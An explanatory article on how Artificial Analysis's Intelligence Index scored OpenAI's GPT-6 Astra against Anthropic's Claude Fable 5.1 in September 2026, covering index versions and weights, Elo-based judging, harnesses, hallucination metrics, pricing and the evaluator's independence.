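# Artificial Analysis's benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

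## The Intelligence Index and the two models compared

GPT-6 Astra is a large language model (a program that reads and writes text and computer code) that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests such models, scored it that day on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests on a scale of 0 to 100. The highest-scoring model on the index at the time was Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had released two days earlier.

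Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice in four days. Under version 4.1.1, in force on 3 September, Astra scored 61 and Fable 5.1 scored 66 (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, under which Fable 5.1 still led, by 57 to 55. On 7 September, it moved to version 4.3, and both models scored 53. The scores fell because the later versions used harder tests, not because the models got worse. Each version has its own fixed set of tests and weights, so scores from different versions are not on the same scale.

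### Two models at one list price

OpenAI released Astra to only some organisations on 3 September. It promised access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers through its API, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available from 1 September. It released the model together with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it reserves for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic described the two Claude models as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

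Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. A model working on a long task rereads the same material at every step, so developers store text it has already processed in a cache and charge less for reading it again.

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
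|---|---|---|
| Input | $10 | $10 |
| Output | $50 | $50 |
| Writing to the cache | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Reading from the cache | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Surcharge on long requests | Above 272,000 input tokens, double for input and cache, half as much again for output | None |

This was a steep rise for OpenAI's customers, as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, cost $4 and $20 at the time. Anthropic kept its main prices the same and cut the price of cache reads by 75%. The cost of a finished task also depends on how much text a model writes to reach an answer, which differs greatly between the two models.

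### The company behind the index

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project. Micah Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers and repeatedly had to work out which model was good, fast and cheap enough for each step. He found almost nobody measuring this independently. He and George Cameron launched their comparison site in January 2024. Two years later they had a little over 20 employees, they said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

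Artificial Analysis runs every test itself because developers' own figures are hard to compare. Hill-Smith gave the example of Google, which needed Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a general-knowledge test and got that result by putting 32 worked examples per topic into the prompt.

The company earns its income from businesses that subscribe to its reports on choosing and deploying AI, and from AI developers that pay for private benchmarking. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith said, though a developer can still be a paying client for private work while its models appear in the public ranking.

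Artificial Analysis also has investors with ties to AI developers. It names Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo among its backers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on an earlier version of the index published by Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, discloses his stake. A profile of Artificial Analysis on the job site Standout puts its funding at $3.5 million and links D'Angelo with OpenAI and Friedman with Meta, both of which have models in the ranking. Shawn Wang, who conducted the Latent Space interview under the name swyx, is another backer, so the founders gave their account of their independence to a friendly interviewer. None of this is evidence that anyone has skewed a score, and the investors' ties are to several rival developers.

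Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote on 1 September that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Fable 5.1. It had also evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5 before release, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 9 September, mentions no such arrangement with OpenAI. But Artificial Analysis published Astra's scores when most customers could not yet use the model, so OpenAI had presumably given it early access. It is unclear when that access began or on what terms.

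When a developer provides early access through a private connection, it could give testers a better model than the one it later sells. Hill-Smith described a "mystery shopper" policy to guard against this, in which Artificial Analysis opens accounts that do not carry its name and repeats its tests through them. He said developers accept this because each wants assurance that its competitors cannot cheat.

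### From about ten tests to one number

A weighted index is the sum of the test scores, each multiplied by its test's weight.

| Test | Weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science quiz | 50% | 90 | 86 |
| Programming | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Office work | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| **Index** | 100% | **71** | **68** |

P's 71 is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40. If the testers replaced the quiz, on which both models score near the maximum, with a harder exam on which P got 40 and Q got 52, P's index would fall to 46 and Q's to 51. Q would then rank above P, although neither model had changed. For this reason, Raschka (2026) stores the version and date with every score he copies from the index into his gallery of model designs.

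The weights also show how little any one test can do. A lead of ten points on a test that carries 10% of the index is worth one index point. Version 4.3, the one that produced the tie, had these weights:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Private | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce work for multi-week business projects from thousands of files | Yes | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other files typical of 44 occupations | No | 10% |
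| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business applications | Yes | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | No | 10% |
| SciCode | Write Python programs for scientific problems | No | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer factual questions correctly | Yes | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Decline to answer instead of answering wrongly | Yes | 5% |
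| GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | No | 10% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reason across documents of about 100,000 tokens | No | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | No | 10% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | Yes | 10% |

On most of these evaluations, the score is the share of tasks a model gets right on its first attempt. The same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Artificial Analysis repeats many of the evaluations. It runs each Terminal-Bench task three times, for instance, and each CritPt problem five times. Hill-Smith said in the interview that the company chooses the number of repeats so that the index is accurate to within one point either way at 95% confidence. He was speaking of an earlier version, and such a margin covers only random variation between runs, not the choice of tests. Scores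 are also rounded, so two models that both score 53 can differ by almost a full point.

"Private" in the table means that the questions or the answers are unpublished. Questions from public tests end up in the text that developers use to train their models, and a model trained on the answers will score well without being more capable. Private evaluations made up 45% of version 4.3, up from 40% of version 4.2 and 20% of version 4.1.

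This protection has limits. Testing a model on private questions means sending them to its developer's computers, where the model runs. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days. A developer who has never seen the questions can also still train a model for that kind of question. Hill-Smith conceded in the interview that developers aim at whatever people measure, and said the only remedy he knew was to keep building new tests.

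### Elo ratings

Two of the evaluations, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA v2, have no simple answer key, because a market analysis or a slide deck is not just right or wrong. Here a judge sees the work of two models on the same task, without their names, and picks the better one. From many such verdicts Artificial Analysis computes an Elo rating for each model, the kind of rating that chess players have. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning. If model A stands d points above model B, the share of comparisons that A should win is

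expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have the same rating, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 90 points, about what Astra had over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, gives 1 / (1 + 0.596), or roughly 63%, so the higher-rated model still loses more than a third of the time. A lead of 400 points gives 91%.

The judges are language models. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three for each verdict, to dilute any preference a judge may have for work from its own family of models. On AA-Briefcase, the judges compare submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation, which produces two ratings. Submissions are also checked against a rubric of requirements that they meet or fail. The company converts the share of requirements met into a third rating through artificial matches between the models' results. The published AA-Briefcase Elo combines all three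 ratings.

To average Elo ratings with scores between 0 and 100, Artificial Analysis converts them with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by 100. A rating of 1,700 becomes 60. A lead of 90 Elo points becomes 4.5 points, which adds about 0.7 to the index at AA-Briefcase's weight of 15%. These figures are approximate for the September versions, because the company documents the formula for AA-Briefcase in its November 2026 methodology for version 5.0.1 and reserves the right to change the constants. It also freezes the rating used for the index when a model is added, so later changes to the model's Elo on the public leaderboard don't affect its index score.

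### Effort levels and harnesses

Buyers of either model can choose how much it reasons before it answers, with effort levels of low, medium, high, xhigh and max. They pay for the reasoning as output tokens. For Fable 5.1, the returns from more reasoning diminish sharply. On version 4.1.1 of the index, it scored 58 at low effort using 13.1 million tokens, 65 at xhigh, and 66 at max using 143.7 million tokens, eleven times as many as at low. The headline scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 are all for max effort, which is the fairest test of a model's best performance but a poor guide to what most users will see or want to pay for.

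A language model by itself only produces text. To search through files or run a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results and lets it continue until it finishes or reaches a turn limit. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA in its own harness, Stirrup. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 it uses mini-SWE-agent, which it described as "a minimal, model-agnostic harness" in a post archived by the newsletter The Code.

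The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. eWeek reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the model scored 62.7% in a neutral harness and 99.9% through OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one call to the next. Giving all models the same plain harness makes the comparison even, but a model may then score lower than it would in the product its developer built for it.

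### Fallback

Artificial Analysis labels the top Fable 5.1 result "max with fallback". Anthropic screens requests to Fable for dangerous subjects, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Through the API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the customer has switched on a fallback, which has another Claude model answer. Artificial Analysis switched the fallback on and counted the substitute's answers rather than scoring those tasks as failures, so its score for Fable 5.1 reflects the work of more than one model.

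Fable produced most of the output tokens on version 4.1.1, while the substitutes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, produced about 4%. For the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis had recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks. These figures are not directly comparable because one counts tokens and the other counts tasks, but Anthropic did loosen the filters between the two measurements. According to Axios, the company cited 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions.

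Vals AI, another testing company, published its results both ways in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The model's score on the company's overall index falls only from 67.87% to 66.85% when every task with a fallback counts as failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was part of the Intelligence Index until version 4.3, it falls from 85.02% to 79.03%. At the 10% weight this test had in version 4.2, that drop would lower the Intelligence Index by about 0.6 points. The drop is much larger on SRE Bench, where the subject itself triggers the filter. There, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback, and the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%.

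Scoring those tasks as failures understates what Fable 5.1 can do, since it might well have solved many of them with the filter off. The blended score is closer to what a customer gets with the fallback on. The substitutes are also strong. Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, when Fable 5.1 scored 66. So the fallback probably moved Fable's index score by well under a point, which would matter little against a five-point lead but could break a tie.

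## 3 September: the first results, level with the previous OpenAI model

GPT-6 Astra entered the Intelligence Index with 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. Astra also trailed Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had just released, according to an Artificial Analysis passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog that day.

OpenAI printed the index scores in its own launch announcement, to one decimal place:

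| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 58.7 |

The 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol is well inside the margin of one point either way that Artificial Analysis aims for, so the scores are no basis for ranking one above the other. The 4.5-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 far exceeds that margin. Astra's score of 61 was still high, ranking eighth of 202 models in its price class, where the median was 36, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the model's page on the Artificial Analysis site.

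Astra used fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same score but cost more overall because its prices were higher, according to the launch-day text reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Astra did better against Sol on Artificial Analysis's separate index of programming tests.

### OpenAI's launch claims

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing on the day of the release (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

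Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, said at the briefing that capabilities had risen more from Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. He based this comparison on the evaluations that OpenAI monitors during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Those evaluations measure the raw model, and scores on them can rise a great deal without a similar improvement in the finished product on any particular test. Clark's claim could therefore be true even though the index score rose by only 0.3 points.

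The launch announcement opened with charts for five tests, as OpenAI published it on 3 September. These are OpenAI's figures for four of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research tasks by typing commands | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
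| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out workflows across business applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

The fifth chart showed the 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that Astra reached only with OpenAI's own adapter.

None of these five tests was in version 4.1.1 of the index, which used an older edition of Terminal-Bench. That version also did not include ExploitBench or OSWorld 2.0, the tests behind two of OpenAI's other prominent claims. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%.

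OpenAI's tables include two tests that were also in the index, and Astra's results on them are less impressive. On GPQA Diamond, a science quiz, it scored 96.0%, against 94.6% for Sol and 93.7% for Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 57.2%, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. OpenAI's figures for the exam are for models with tools, while Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on it, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

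So OpenAI's figures and the index score can both be right. A developer chooses which tests to put at the top of an announcement and has every reason to choose the ones where its new model gained most. OpenAI also reported the highest score at any effort level. The index had little room left to measure some kinds of progress. Fable 5.1 already scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so even a perfect model could have gained only about 1.4 index points over it on that test. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led Sol by more than 20 percentage points.

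On 4 September, the French trade site LeMagIT (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d'OpenAI* that Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had found no major advance. The article named programming and a large reduction in hallucinations as the model's strengths.

### The nine evaluations in version 4.1.1

Version 4.1.1 had been in use for four weeks when Astra came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it on 6 August as a minor update, with a corrected edition of one test and a new model to mark the answers on three others. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, though Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The new marker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced markers from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. Using an OpenAI model to mark other OpenAI models is not ideal, but Luna compares each answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room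 for bias than judging an essay would. Artificial Analysis chose it for its agreement with human markers.

Seven of the nine evaluations were still in the index under version 4.3, some in later editions: GDPval-AA v2 (office work), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (technical jobs), SciCode (scientific programming), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions), CritPt (research physics), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) and AA-LCR (long documents). From Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions that consist entirely of text. The other two evaluations were:

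- **τ³-Banking.** The model acts as a customer-service agent for a bank. It has to deal with a simulated customer and use the bank's software correctly. The test comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents.
- **GPQA Diamond.** The model answers multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at the level of a graduate student.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, with version 4.1, and announced no change to them in August. The company's articles discuss only the more notable scores, so the table has gaps.

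| Evaluation | Weight | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 1,853 Elo | About 45 Elo lower |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 91.4% | – |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 59.1% | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 67.2% | 4 points higher |
| SciCode | 8% | 62.0% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (OpenAI's figures) | 6% | 93.7% | 96.0% against 94.6% |
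| AA-LCR | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt | 6% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 27.4% | 49% against 8% |

Fable 5.1 had set records on several of these tests two days before Astra's release. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured, above the previous best of 55.5% from Fable 5. It also set records by narrow margins on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode, and beat Fable 5 by nine points on τ³-Banking.

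The scores in the table account for about 52 of Fable 5.1's 66 index points. The other 14 or so must come from τ³-Banking, CritPt and AA-LCR, which means its scores on those three tests average roughly 52%. Those tests therefore still had room to separate strong models, unlike GPQA Diamond, on which all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6%, so that whole range is worth 0.2 index points. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond the next day.

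### AA-Omniscience: knowing and declining

Astra's clearest improvement over Sol was on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis reported that at max effort, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher.

The original version of the test had 6,000 questions, of which the company had published 600. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes four possible grades for each answer: correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted. The company derives three figures from them:

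- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know has a rate close to 100%.
- **The AA-Omniscience Index** combines the two. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer costs a point, and declining has no effect. The result, scaled by the number of questions, runs from -100 to 100. At 0, a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

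Suppose, for illustration, that Sol answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 50, it answers 46 (92%) wrongly and declines 4. With the four-point gain in accuracy, Astra answers 54 correctly. Of the remaining 46, it answers about 23 (51%) wrongly and declines the other 23.

| Of 100 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 54 |
| Wrong | 46 | 23 |
| Declined | 4 | 23 |
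| AA-Omniscience Index | 4 | 31 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 48% | 30% |

The number of wrong answers falls by half, and would do so under almost any reasonable assumption about starting accuracy. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right, so a rate of 51% does not mean that half of Astra's answers are false, as the last row shows. The rate measures what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, and how often it doesn't know depends on its accuracy.

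A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions, but its accuracy falls if it would have answered some of them correctly. Artificial Analysis noted that accuracy had fallen this way with some other models but not with Astra. In the example, Astra declines 19 more questions than Sol and still gets four more right. Most of the additional refusals must therefore have replaced wrong answers, which is what the test is meant to encourage.

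On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, which tests for false claims by a model about its own capabilities, the rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. Such claims are a different kind of error from getting a historical date wrong, so the result supports the direction of the change but is weak evidence of its size on factual questions.

Fable 5.1 behaves differently from Astra. It answers 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured by 1 September, but its hallucination rate is 72.6%. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 67 right and 24 wrong, partially answers about 2 and declines 7. Its AA-Omniscience Index is therefore about 43. Fable 5 has the same score, with slightly fewer correct and slightly fewer wrong answers.

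Whether Astra is more reliable than Fable 5.1 depends on its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. If Astra gets more than about 53% of the questions right, it gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1. It would need to get about 63% right to match Fable 5.1's combined score. Artificial Analysis claimed no accuracy record for Astra, so Fable 5.1 probably still answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic still led in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 beat second-placed GPT-6.2 Astra on the accuracy part of a revised test.

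Fable 5.1's extra knowledge may be worth the extra errors to someone who checks each fact, but a model that declines to answer is safer for someone who passes answers on unchecked. The Intelligence Index favours knowledge, because it gives accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination. Even so, Astra's lower hallucination rate gained it about 0.9 index points on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was therefore ahead by about 5.4 points on the rest of the index, including accuracy.

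### GDPval-AA v2: fewer turns and a lower rating

Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, the evaluation with the largest weight. In its article of 9 September, Artificial Analysis reported a drop of about 45 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a judge comparing the two models' work on the same task would prefer Astra's about 44% of the time. The drop is small but noticeable, and it is awkward for OpenAI, which created the tasks to measure economically valuable work.

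For each of the 220 tasks, the model gets the reference files and an isolated computer to work on. It can search the web, read pages, view images and run commands, and it can submit its files at any point. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the limit from 100 turns to 250. In each turn, the model writes a message, usually with an instruction to a tool, and receives the result.

The company also reset the scale in June so that human performance is 1,000. Taken literally, Fable 5.1's rating of 1,853 means that judges would prefer its work to a human professional's more than 99% of the time. But the judging models may favor thoroughness and tidy formatting more than an employer would. A small difference between two models' ratings may also reflect the judges' preferences as much as the usefulness of the work.

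Astra took far fewer turns than its competitors:

| Model, at max effort | Turns per GDPval-AA v2 task |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 |

Artificial Analysis reported the turn counts alongside the drop in rating without claiming that one caused the other. They could be connected, because a model that stops early may skip checking its work. After writing a slide deck, for example, a model can convert it to images, check them and fix a table that runs off the page, but each of these steps takes turns. Astra used less than a tenth of the 250 turns it was allowed, so the limit was not the reason it stopped.

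Two other results fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took the most turns and had the highest ratings, 1,853 and 1,824. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that was added to the index a day later, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse. Astra would show that pattern if it skipped a final check of the layout.

But the number of turns is a poor measure of how much work a model does, because one model may run five commands in a single turn where another takes five turns. Working faster also did not hurt Astra on OSWorld 2.0, where OpenAI reported that it scored higher than Sol in about 47% less time per task. The style of the documents is another possible cause. OpenAI trained Astra to include only the context that matters and to avoid repeating unnecessary information, and judges might prefer a more exhaustive report.

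Some of the 45-point drop could also be noise. It is not much larger than the 29-point Elo gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis treats as too small to separate them because their confidence intervals overlap. Fewer turns are a plausible but untested explanation for the lower rating. A simple test would be to tell Astra to inspect and revise its files before submitting them, and then see whether its rating recovers.

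### How the gains and losses cancelled out

Weighted by test, Astra's changes on AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA v2 would alone have put it about 1.5 points ahead of Sol. The drop of 45 Elo points counts as 2.25 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Evaluation | Change from Sol to Astra | Weight | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | +41 | 4% | +1.64 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 | 8% | +0.32 |
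| GDPval-AA v2 | −2.25 | 20% | −0.45 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.51** |

The actual difference was 0.3, so something else must have lowered Astra's score by about 1.2 points. An average loss of about 2 points across the seven remaining tests, which together make up 68% of the index, could explain this.

The index may also have missed Astra's improvement on long documents, which OpenAI presented as one of its strengths. In OpenAI's own test, the model has to find one passage among eight similar ones in a very long text. Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on the longest texts. AA-LCR uses much shorter material and tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from several documents, which is a different task.

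Astra's rating on GDPval-AA v2 may also have been lower on launch day than the figure published six days later implies. Fable 5's rating on this test was 1,818 in June, but by 1 September Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 130 points above it at 1,853, which implies a rating of about 1,723 for Fable 5. A similar change could account for part of the gap, but to account for all of it, Astra would have to have been about 165 points behind Sol on 3 September instead of 45.

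Most of Astra's gain on AA-Omniscience came from its lower hallucination rate, a component with a weight of only 4%. If that rate had stayed at 92%, Astra would have scored about 59.6 and ranked below Sol. In January, when version 4.0 came out, DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* observed that the leading models were nearly level except in a few areas, such as hallucination rates and document creation. Astra did better than Sol in the first of these areas and worse in the second. A company that wanted a model to look up facts could reasonably have seen Astra as a clear step forward on 3 September, while one that wanted finished spreadsheets and reports had some reason to stay with the cheaper Sol.

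## 4 September: version 4.2 puts Astra second, behind Fable 5.1

The day after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of the index with version 4.2. Fable 5.1 stayed first, and Astra rose to second after trailing at least four models on 3 September. Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tied the day before. Meta ranked third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google.

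Artificial Analysis announced the order of the models and the size of Astra's gain, but the scores of 57 for Fable 5.1 and 55 for Astra come from press coverage. Three days later, Artificial Analysis published a score of 53 for Fable 5.1 under version 4.3. This is consistent with the earlier 57, because version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench that accounts for a drop of 3.9 points.

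The company described version 4.2 as an interim update that brought forward parts of a planned version 5. It said it had held back changes during the recent model launches to keep the index stable, but the leading models were now improving too fast for it to keep waiting. Some users objected to the timing.

### New weights and repaired graders

Version 4.2 added two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and dropped GPQA Diamond, the science quiz on which the leading models were all close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis also changed the weight of every test that stayed:

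| Evaluation | Weight in version 4.1.1 | Weight in version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% |
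| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – |

The combined weight of GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking fell from half of the index to a quarter. The two new tests together make up 25% of the index, the same amount as that drop.

Scores fell partly because version 4.2 replaced an easy test, GPQA Diamond, with a hard one, GDP.pdf. GPQA Diamond had contributed about 5.6 of Fable 5.1's 66 points. GDP.pdf has a larger weight but contributed only 2.6 points to the model's score.

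Artificial Analysis said private tests make up 40% of version 4.2, double their share in version 4.1. By the weights in the table, the share rose from 18%. AA-Briefcase added 15 of the 22 percentage points, and heavier weights for AA-Omniscience and CritPt added the other 7. The company keeps the instructions, files and marking criteria private for all scored AA-Briefcase tasks, but for CritPt it withholds only the solutions.

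The company also repaired the grading of four tests:

- **SciCode.** It raised the time limit for running a model's program from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had counted as failures. It then regraded the results.
- **AA-LCR.** It corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys and gave the marking model additional instructions.
- **GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase.** It changed how it selects the pairs of submissions that judges compare, and it re-anchored both Elo scales by fixing one model at a set value and measuring the others from there. The aim was to keep existing ratings steadier when new models join.

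These repairs are sensible, but they could change a model's position between the two versions even on tests whose questions stayed the same.

### How AA-Briefcase works

Artificial Analysis had launched AA-Briefcase in June as a separate test of office work on long projects. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, which cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing the tasks. Each project spans several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. A task might require a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

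The source material is as messy as a real company's. It has nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other.

A task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the task description and the project's files for that week, on an isolated computer without internet access.
2. It has up to 500 turns to search the files, run programs and write documents. Models that can process images can also look at the pages they have produced. No one answers questions along the way, so the model has to record any assumptions it makes.
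3. It submits its finished files, or gives up and states a reason.
4. A judge marks each item of the rubric as a pass or a fail. The items cover whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the source files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions.
5. In separate comparisons with another model's submission for the same task, judges choose the one with the better analysis and the one with the more professional presentation. They can also declare a tie.
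6. The company merges the rubric results and both sets of comparisons into the AA-Briefcase Elo. A fixed rule, not a judge, decides the artificial matches that turn the rubric results into a rating.

The combination is meant to expose work that looks polished but is wrong, which a judge of presentation alone might reward.

The weeks are part of the scenario, not a model's working time. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. Models start each task afresh instead of continuing from their own earlier submissions. Where a later task depends on an earlier document, Artificial Analysis can give every model the same standard version. This keeps the comparison fair, since poor work in one week cannot ruin the rest of a project. It also removes a difficulty of real long projects, in which people have to deal with their earlier mistakes.

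The panel has three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one judge marks each rubric item, and it is the same judge for every model, so all models face the same standard on that item. The judge sees the submitted files but not the sources they cite. It can check that a report cites a specific source, but it must rely on the rubric to determine whether a figure from that source is right.

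In the test's June results, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task description and about 40% of those that needed five or more source files.

### Better analysis, weaker presentation

Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase on 4 September, followed by Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The order of the two Claude models is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' later *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard uses recalculated ratings and puts Fable 5.1 at 1,669 and Opus 5 at 1,653, each plus or minus about eight points.

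On 4 September, Artificial Analysis put Astra's gain over Sol at about 85 Elo points. On 9 September, when it announced the tie with Fable 5.1, it put the gain at about 90 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The difference changes Astra's expected share of wins by less than one percentage point.

Astra's gain came from the rubric and the quality of its analysis. Its presentation rating was lower than Sol's, which was still the highest of any model. Its gains on the other two ratings must therefore have averaged well above 90 points. For example, if the three ratings counted equally and Astra had lost 30 points on presentation, it would have needed an average gain of 150 on the other two to finish 90 ahead.

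The June results fit the suspicion that Astra lost ground on GDPval-AA v2 because it stopped early and skipped checks of its layout. In June, models with high presentation ratings looked at their own pages far more often before submitting them. Fable 5 did so 21 times per task on average, Opus 4.8 12 times, GPT-5.4 Mini twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only about once in ten tasks.

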